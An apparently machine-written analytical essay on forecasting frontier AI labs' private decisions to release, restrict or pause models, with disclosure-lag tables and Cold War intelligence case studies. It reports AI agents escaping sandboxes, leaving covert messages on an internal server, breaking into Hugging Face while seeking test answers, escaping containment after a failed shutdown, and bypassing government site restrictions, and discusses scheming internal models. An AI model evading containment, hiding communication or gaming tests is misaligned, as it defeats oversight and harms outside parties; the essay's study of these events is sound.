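# Forecasting the secret release and pause decisions of frontier AI company leaders

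## The decisions, who takes them and what outsiders can see

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Their leaders decide whether to train each model, whether to let their own staff use it, whom to sell it to and whether to stop. They make most of these decisions in private, and outsiders usually learn of them later, if at all. The disclosure lag is the time between a decision and the first public report of it.

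Governments, rival companies and civil society groups have reason to want earlier notice. Officials who expect a model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, can patch their own systems first. Forecasting in this field means estimating the probability that a few executives will do something, or have already done it, from whatever signs outsiders can see. Intelligence agencies have long faced a similar task with foreign leaders, and several of the concepts below come from their work.

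### Seven decisions

| Decision | What it settles | What outsiders normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Whether to commit computing power and staff to a new model | Little or nothing about the particular run |
| Continuing it | Whether to carry on as tests show what the unfinished model can do | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | Whether people inside the company may use the model | Usually nothing until release; for some Anthropic models, a published risk analysis |
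| Restricted release | Which chosen customers, testers or agencies get access | An announcement, or a leak |
| General release | Whether any paying customer or member of the public gets access | The release itself, usually with test results |
| Withdrawal | Whether to end access that users already have | The loss of access, at once; the reasons may stay private |
| Pause | Whether to stop or delay training, testing, internal use or release | What the company chooses to announce, unless it misses a date it had promised |

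These decisions don't always come in the same order. Staff can use an early version of a model while training continues, and a pause can come at any stage. But outsiders can see more towards the end of the sequence, and they can't notice a pause in work they didn't know about.

### Who decides

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or stops. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. These frameworks are good public evidence of who makes the final decision, but they describe procedure, not what happens in a given meeting.

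Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, staff experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, receive the report and decide whether its assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the board, learn of the decision afterwards. The policy requires their explicit approval of a report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, that is, on the claim that Anthropic's models add little danger given what rivals' models can already do.

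OpenAI's arrangement is similar. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The group can recommend deploying, running more tests or strengthening protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A board committee on safety and security oversees these choices, and executives brief it on the safety tests for major releases, according to *Update on safety and security practices*.

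At both companies, then, a forecaster is mostly predicting what a handful of executives will decide. More people know about a decision than make it. Anthropic commits to sharing each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might talk to outsiders.

The rules also constrain some decisions more than others. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It also requires safeguards during development, but only for models with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to such harm. Anthropic now decides whether to pause largely at its own discretion. Williams and Freund describe how, in February 2026, the company removed language implying that it would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable. That April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause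 whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

Since June 2026, US officials have also had a part in some decisions. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Officials and the developer choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

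Government involvement soon went beyond the voluntary design. On 12 June the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with officials, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Quartz (2026) described the result as a government-curated access list. In July *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both labs, though the White House denied giving approvals.

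The dispute matters for forecasting because, if officials choose the partners, a close study of the lab's executives will miss the people who decide. Outsiders also can't read the rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials went through the framework with invited companies in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things nobody outside could establish. According to Axios' sources, the framework leaves out open models and limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so a lab may have been using a model internally for some time before the government sees it.

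### Why internal deployment matters

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the nonprofit evaluator METR in January 2025, describes three dangers that testing a model before its public release does little or nothing to prevent. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Employees may misuse it, with a few people deciding in secret what to do with a very powerful tool. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's computers, possibly during training. In much of their safety testing, labs have assumed that a model is harmless while it stays inside the company, since no customer can misuse it.

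METR adds that a company can end the danger of its staff misusing a model by no longer using it, but someone could still steal the weights. A decision to train (see the first row of the table) therefore creates a risk that a later decision not to release does not remove.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Its economic argument starts with AI researchers, who are a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour. A model that can do part of their work helps to build a successor that can do more of it, so the leading lab extends its lead. That lab then has a reason to keep its best system from customers and competitors, perhaps for as long as the system is in use.

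In their account, this creates two dangers. The lab could unknowingly hand its research over to a "scheming" model, which covertly and strategically pursues its own goals and gains resources and influence as the work proceeds. The company could also accumulate enough power, unobserved, to disrupt democratic institutions.

Most of this is reasoning about incentives. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is no public evidence on whether labs apply lighter scrutiny to internal systems. Anthropic, however, accepts part of the argument. It writes in its policy that the near-term risk of sabotage by AI comes mainly from models that AI companies use extensively themselves, because those models could tamper with the training of their successors. METR also grants that there is a case for some secrecy, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of.

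If Stix and colleagues are right about the incentive to hold models back, public releases will become a poorer guide to which models a lab has.

### Whether, when, and whether already

A forecaster can ask whether a lab will make a decision, when it will do so, and whether it has already done so without outsiders knowing. The GPT-5.6 release shows how these questions can differ. On 25 June, The Information reported a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about a limited rollout, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) recounts. OpenAI announced the restriction the next day. It may well have already decided to restrict the model by 24 June, when a forecaster could still have asked whether it would.

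In its announcement, OpenAI said that it planned general release "in the coming weeks", so a forecaster could be fairly confident that the release would happen but unsure whether it would happen by a given Friday. Questions about timing need a deadline, and the probability can change a good deal depending on the date chosen.

Whether a lab has already acted is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because silence is weak evidence when labs disclose decisions long after making them. Anthropic, for example, commits to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose certain risks significantly beyond those of the models it has already analysed publicly. But it may make that determination some time after staff begin using the model, and the commitment does not require it to disclose models below that threshold. Its staff could therefore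 be using a stronger model during a month in which it discloses nothing.

### Secrets and mysteries, capability and intention

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that someone is hiding, such as the contents of Altman's memo before it leaked, and better access uncovers it. A mystery is something the leader has not yet decided, so no amount of access will settle it. Williams and Freund judge it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet the unilateral commitments that remain in its policy. Quite possibly Anthropic's executives do not know either, and someone who read every internal file might find only the clause that leaves the executives free to choose.

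Many decisions begin as mysteries, become secrets when the leader decides, and become public after the disclosure lag. Outsiders can't easily tell which stage a decision has reached. Even a forecaster who uncovers a secret decision can be wrong about the outcome, because plans change. OpenAI wrote that it believes in broad access and that it limited GPT-5.6 only at the government's request, so a forecaster who knew the company's preference could still have got the release wrong.

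Analysts also separate capability, what an actor could do, from intention, what the actor means to do. (AI researchers use "capability" for what a model can do.) A lab has the capability to make a general release when it has a finished model, enough computing power to serve customers and the safeguards its framework requires. These take time to build and tend to leave traces, while an intention can change in an afternoon without leaving any. Evidence about capability is therefore most useful for ruling out releases, since a lab without a finished model will not release one this week. It is much less useful for predicting what a lab that could release will choose to do. Sometimes even knowing both capability and intention is not enough to forecast the outcome. On the morning of 12 June, Anthropic was able to keep Fable 5 on sale and, as far as anyone can tell, wanted to.

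### Measuring signs and forecasts

Suppose that labs have announced launch dates for 100 models and postponed 10 of those launches. The base rate of postponement, meaning how often this kind of event has happened in comparable cases, is 10%.

Suppose also that the labs had asked their outside testers for extra weeks before 6 of the 10 postponed launches and before 18 of the 90 that went ahead on time. Such a request is an indicator, an observable event that is more likely if the decision is coming or already made. It preceded 60% of postponements and 20% of punctual launches, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that the request is three times as probable when a postponement is coming as when it is not. A rare decision can still be unlikely after a useful indicator appears. In this example, the labs postponed only 6 of the 24 launches that followed such a request, or 25%.

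Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. A forecaster who gives each of those 24 launches a 25% chance of postponement, and sees 6 postponed, is well calibrated. A forecaster who says 10% for all 100 launches is also well calibrated, but does not identify any launch as riskier than the others.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.56 if the lab postpones and 0.06 if it does not. Over all 100 launches, forecasting 10% every time scores 0.090, while forecasting 25% when the sign appears and 5% when it does not scores about 0.083. Forecasting 0% every time scores 0.100, which is still far better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Because a low score is easy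 to get when events are rare, the fair comparison is with a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

Forecasters cannot calculate calibration or a Brier score until they know the outcome. They know it within a day for a general release, but they may never be able to score a forecast about an internal deployment that the company never discloses.

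## Releases withheld and training paused, 2019 to 2026

Testing how well outsiders can forecast these decisions requires a list of past ones, with the date of each and the date the public first learned of it. Before 2026, such a list would have had few entries. In 2026, the public learned of about a dozen decisions to withhold or restrict a model, or to stop or restart work on one. OpenAI made most of them, and the companies generally gave reasons more readily than dates.

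### Three early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and critics have made the same complaint about later delays.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing and adjusting it in secret before announcing it on 14 March 2023. Microsoft and dozens of outside testers knew about the model during that time, but the public had only rumours.

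OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while it was still keeping GPT-4 secret. Helen Toner, an outside director at the time, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. A source among the outside directors therefore could not have warned a forecaster about it.

### Claude Mythos and the June restrictions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, so it gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software to let them repair their own systems first. According to Anthropic's accompanying technical report, its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Outsiders got some notice on 26 March, when Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left in a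 publicly accessible data store.

The two interventions in June belong in a separate category because government officials prompted them. The Commerce Department's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became public almost at once, when customers lost access. The officials who had asked for the GPT-5.6 restriction knew about it some time before the public learned of it from the leaked memo.

### The Hugging Face incident

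Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline, which is useful here because it covers what people inside the company knew as well as what the public heard.

OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. The company began training it in May or June in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers, many of which had no internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents (copies of a model that act on their own to complete a task) began using that server as a message board by leaving files there for one another. They also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server.

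An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. But the leaders who dealt with the server's outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Engineers rebuilt the server, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The test in use had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that couldn't solve those tasks searched for answers elsewhere. On 11 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over the next day they spread through several of its computing clusters. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day.

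OpenAI told the public two days after the alert, but about eight weeks after the first observation by one of its own teams. A forecaster who had known in June what that team knew would have had some reason to expect a stop. So would OpenAI's leaders, but they don't seem to have known either.

### The reinforcement-learning pause and Astra

OpenAI reacted in stages. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well.) The company described this pause in the past tense on 18 August.

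The public learned of the pause roughly 14 to 30 days after it started. The pause lasted two weeks and had ended by 18 August, so it began no later than 4 August. If it was a response to the incident, it can't have begun before 19 July. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July, after OpenAI's disclosure, which would narrow the range to 18 to 28 days.

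Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. The company disclosed the restart four days later.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, as defined in its safety framework, in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model has this ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The company published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

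A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay releasing Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of hacking risks.

The delay was short. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to make the model available "soon", with the most advanced hacking functions going first to a small group of testers. A forecast of a long withholding based on the August finding would have been wrong, even though OpenAI confirmed the finding.

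### The September stop

On 20 September another internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. While working on a research question, it used a gap in the network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

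OpenAI published its report on the escape on Friday 25 September and disclosed other incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. Hours later the public learned that it had paused training, in a broader stop than the one in the summer. According to TechSpot, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one.

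It is not clear when OpenAI decided to stop work. Condon writes that it decided hours after Friday's disclosures, whereas TechSpot reports only that the announcement came then. The lag between decision and announcement was about five days if OpenAI stopped work as soon as it understood the escape, and almost zero if Condon is right.

The following Monday, OpenAI said it was also withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that The Wall Street Journal reported the story first.

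The restart attracted less attention than the stop, but it illustrates the forecasting problem better. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's new containment measures and the resumption of training. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) followed a day later. But the company had already resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a news flash on a Chinese financial site, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The flash misprints the date of the incident, so the 1 October date is slightly uncertain. For about three weeks, outsiders estimating when OpenAI would resume training were forecasting something that had already happened.

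### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted to the forum LessWrong). Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this one followed no known incident, and Amodei said explicitly that none had prompted it.

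Amodei wrote that the company had "recently" made the decision, so its leaders could have decided before or after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq earlier that month.

Anthropic also adopted a trial rule for internal deployment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at improving later models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The rule gives forecasters a minimum interval, but to use it they would need to know when training ended, which labs do not normally announce.

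### How long the public waited

| Decision | Date of decision | First public report | Disclosure lag | Stated reason | Who knew earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 | By 14 Feb 2019 | 14 Feb 2019 | Unknown | Misleading text | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI holds GPT-4 for testing | Aug 2022 | 14 Mar 2023 | About 7 months | Safety testing | Microsoft, outside testers |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT | By 30 Nov 2022 | 30 Nov 2022 | Unknown | To learn from users | Staff, but not the outside directors |
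| Anthropic lets staff use Claude Mythos | 24 Feb 2026 | 26 Mar (leak) | 30 days | None needed | Anthropic staff |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos | By 7 Apr | 26 Mar (leaked plan) | Unknown | Hacking ability | Early customers |
| Government suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | When access ended | Almost none | Government directive | US officials |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6 | By 25 June | 25 June (leak) | Unknown | Government request | US officials, OpenAI staff |
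| OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-running model | Before 20 July | 20 July | Longer than the pause | Unwanted behaviour | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | 19 July to 4 Aug | 18 Aug | 14 to 30 days | Securing its research systems | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | 6 or 7 Aug | 7 Aug | A day at most | Possible Critical hacking ability | US administration |
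| OpenAI restarts its largest run | 28 Aug | 1 Sept | 4 days | New safeguards in place | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI stops training after an escape | 20 to 25 Sept | 25 Sept | 5 days at most | Gap in containment | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 Sept | 28 Sept | Unknown | Risk of unauthorised actions | The Wall Street Journal's sources |
| OpenAI restarts training | 1 Oct | 23 Oct | 22 days | Stronger containment | OpenAI staff |
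| Anthropic delays pretraining | By 30 Nov | 30 Nov | Unknown | Higher safety standard | Anthropic staff |

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI had announced that result about two months earlier. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's standard tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and restored limited access before the public learned of the pause.

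The known lags between a decision and its disclosure run from less than a day to about seven months. OpenAI was quickest with Astra, when it was announcing a danger that governments and security teams might need to prepare for. It was much slower to announce that it had resumed training in October. The internal deployment of Mythos became public after a month, through a mistake. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the companies' incentives, since companies can reassure critics by announcing a stop but invite questions by disclosing a restart or the internal use of a powerful model.

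Whether a forecast is right can also depend on how the question defines a pause. Condon counts the September stop as OpenAI's second in three months. By the broader definition used here, which includes delays to testing, internal use and release, OpenAI paused at least five times between the spring and the end of September.

### Delays for ordinary reasons

Labs also miss dates because a model is unfinished or not good enough. In December 2023 The Information reported that Google had delayed the launch of Gemini because the model handled some languages poorly. Google announced Gemini days later, but the largest version did not reach users until February. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Elon Musk had promised xAI's Grok 3, which depended on a huge new data centre,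 for the end of 2024. He announced in early January 2025 that pretraining was complete, and the model came out in February.

None of these companies claimed to be holding back for safety. But to outsiders, the delays looked much like a safety pause that nobody had explained yet, because an expected date passed and no model appeared. The two kinds of delay can also overlap. GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence was both a commercial strength and the source of the safety worry, so one could fairly call the model unsafe or just unfinished.

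Forecasters would find plenty of delays to count, but to estimate a base rate for safety pauses they would have to rely on what the companies said about their motives.

### Caution, publicity or timing

The events at OpenAI fit the straightforward explanation for a safety pause, which is that executives were worried. Its pauses followed a break-in, a test result and an escape. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring it introduced with them used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and it described "great cost and delays" to its research. It also told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the later *Path to Astra*, which says OpenAI paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems. The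 two statements may refer to different measures.

The interpretation of these decisions as publicity starts from their timing. OpenAI's September pause became public within hours of a batch of embarrassing disclosures. OpenAI announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to open the company's annual developer conference. Anthropic was also under pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

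But the timing is weak evidence of motive, because an alarming incident could lead executives to pause whether they were worried about safety or about their image. Sacrifices that continue after the news coverage fades are better evidence, so Anthropic's staff transfers count for more than its announcement. Amodei said that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Outsiders will be able to check some of this over time, since people change their job titles and talk to former colleagues.

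Commercial timing is the hardest explanation to rule out. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would have set Anthropic back very little. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because someone inside the company would expose it. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, but a weaker one against a company describing a convenient gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

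Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But how much a six-week delay matters also depends on what rivals are doing. A third commenter observed that OpenAI had just lost about as much time to its own safety problems, so Anthropic could wait six weeks without falling as far behind as it would have in the spring.

Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that they rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, after dipping below the $83 offer price the week before. Those figures imply a previous close of about $91.50, so the shares had already recovered by more than $8 before Amodei published anything.

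Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic had a comfortable lead. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend, which Anthropic had not confirmed, of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Either way, the executives could not have been sure beforehand that the company's value would rise, and we can infer little from the rise about why they chose to delay. It does weaken one argument for their sincerity, because a pause is stronger evidence of worry when it lowers a company's value than when it raises it.

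Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes does not, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. That seems about right for OpenAI as well, and it makes forecasting harder because each motive points to different signs. If worry drives pauses, forecasters should watch incidents and test results. A company mainly concerned with its image will respond more to hearings and protests, and one that pauses when it has little to lose will time its pauses according to its own training schedule and its rivals' progress. Incidents and test results have been the best predictors in the cases so far, but Anthropic's delay would have surprised anyone who watched only those.

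### The decisions nobody disclosed

The table can contain only decisions that became public, so its lags understate lags in general. Suppose labs paused work 20 times in 2026, disclosing ten of those pauses within a week and the other ten after a year. A list compiled in December 2026 would contain only the first ten, with an average lag of less than a week, while the true average would be about six months.

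There is good reason to think the gap is real. The pause in access to OpenAI's long-running model is on the list only because the company later chose to write about it. Some of its safety incidents also stayed private for weeks or months. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes how an OpenAI model took over a wiki page as a message board while the company kept the matter quiet and dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Decisions to stop work because of such incidents could stay hidden for just as long.

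OpenAI's many entries do not show that it pauses more often than other labs. It may have more incidents or disclose more of them, and after July reporters, senators and outside investigators were looking closely at its work. Google, Meta and xAI have no safety pauses in the table, either because they had none or because they paused training without disclosing it.

The list also omits cases where executives received a worrying test result and carried on. Forecasters need those cases to measure how well such results predict a pause. Labs have little reason to publicise alarming results that changed nothing, and if every one on record preceded a pause, they would look like excellent indicators. The events of May and early July at OpenAI are a rare exception. A team saw agents using the internet without permission, and the company restarted its tests after an outage. Outsiders know about this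 only because the agents went on to break into another company.

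## How intelligence agencies have fared at foreseeing leaders' secret decisions

Almost everything outsiders know about pauses and restarts at AI companies comes from the companies themselves. The surprises that governments have suffered are better documented. After a serious surprise, governments usually let reviewers read the classified files, and decades later the other side's archives may open too. Historians can then compare the date of a forecast with the date of the decision.

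In each of the five cases below, a leader surprised at least part of the US or Israeli government, so we can't use them to estimate how often agencies get such forecasts right. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) points out that successes are less visible and often stay classified. A warning that lets a government deter an attack can also look like a false alarm afterwards. The cases are more useful for finding where a forecast went wrong.

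### Cuba, 1962

In late July 1962 Soviet cargo ships began arriving in Cuba in unprecedented numbers. By early September American U-2 spy planes had photographed anti-aircraft missile sites on the island. On 19 September the US intelligence agencies approved a joint forecast of Soviet intentions, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), usually known as SNIE 85-3-62.

The analysts judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They recognised that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage. But they thought deploying them would be incompatible with Soviet practice, because Moscow would be taking a far greater risk than it had before. They thought even a Soviet submarine base in Cuba was more likely.

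Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had already proposed putting the missiles in Cuba on 21 May to the Presidium, the ruling body of the Soviet Communist Party (CPSU). The notes in the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962) read, "Carry this out secretly. Then declare it." Three days later the Presidium approved the plan unanimously, subject to Castro's agreement, according to the Soviet General Staff's *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum* (1962).

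The American analysts were therefore forecasting a decision that had been made almost four months earlier. In the terms introduced earlier, they mistook a secret for a mystery when they wrote that the Soviets were probably still uncertain about their military plans for Cuba. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review, quotes the passage (Lehman, 1962).

The agencies could hardly have seen the missiles before they approved the forecast. Lehman estimates that the first large pieces of equipment landed on 7 or 8 September and reached the launch sites near San Cristóbal on about the 17th, two days before the approval. No U-2 photographed those sites until 14 October. Officials at a White House meeting on 10 September were reluctant to risk another incident, because one U-2 had recently strayed over Soviet territory and another had been lost over China. Dean Rusk, the secretary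 of state, insisted on short flights, and the planners had to promise to avoid the known anti-aircraft sites.

One senior official, CIA director John McCone, did expect the missiles. He raised the possibility in August and again in later cables, because he could not see why the Soviets would build such expensive air defences unless they wanted to hide something behind them. He was right, but his argument was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because Moscow had also supplied anti-aircraft missiles to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia without placing nuclear missiles there.

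Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced the forecast, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He counted more than a thousand reports from people in Cuba over six months, of which the CIA's inspector general had picked out eight that might relate to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but that none had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, his staff had relied on Moscow's record of caution in earlier crises. He argued that they had judged the American reaction correctly and that Khrushchev had misjudged it, writing that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

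Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a later critique in the CIA's journal, finds that nobody had tested the assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. Smith adds that Khrushchev expected working missiles to stop the United States from acting once it discovered them. The analysts had correctly seen that he feared an invasion, but they thought this fear would keep him from sending missiles when it was one of his reasons for sending them.

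Kent argues persuasively that the reports of missiles came too late. His defence is weaker on how much confidence the analysts should have placed in precedent, because Moscow already seemed to be departing from it. Lehman notes that the shipments were moving much faster than in earlier Soviet arms programmes and that Soviet crews were probably manning the new sites. Only a month earlier, Soviet crews had sailed submarines on war patrols for Indonesia during its dispute with the Netherlands. According to a memorandum reproduced in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, McCone told colleagues on 31 October that the forecast had been made without fully appraising the available reports. These signs were a reason to give nuclear missiles a higher probability, though none pointed to them in particular.

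### Israel, 1973

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) explains that Israel expected 48 hours' clear warning of an Egyptian attack, enough time to call up its reserves. Its military intelligence service relied on a theory known as "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israeli raids deep into Egypt, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory drew on excellent sources, and for several years events seemed to confirm it.

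In 1972, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, dropped his plan to open a war with a bombing campaign and decided on a smaller war. Egyptian troops would take a strip of the Sinai peninsula under the cover of their existing air defences, and the fighting would force Israel to negotiate. The Israelis still expected the bombing campaign and kept watching Egyptian airfields for signs of it.

The Israelis had plenty of other evidence. King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, several weeks before the attack. Egyptian and Syrian forces moved into emergency positions, and on the night of 4 October the Israelis learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, did not give up the theory, though he later testified that the evacuation had troubled him and that he could not explain it. On the night before the war, a well-placed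 Egyptian source warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

Egypt had supplied innocent explanations for much of this. According to Copple, it had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, so an autumn build-up looked normal. About a week before the attack, Egypt announced it was mobilising reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it said it had released 20,000 of them. The exercises pushed the likelihood ratio of a build-up towards 1, since the Israelis saw one every year whether or not a war was coming.

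Israel ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, and the attack came that afternoon. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Sadat had made the main decision about a year earlier. Israel had good information about Egypt's forces throughout, but interpreted it using an outdated view of what Sadat wanted.

### Afghanistan, 1979

In March 1979 Afghanistan's communist government, which was facing a revolt, asked Moscow for troops. The Soviet leaders refused because an invasion would damage relations with the West and draw their army into another country's civil war. American analysts had expected a refusal for much the same reasons.

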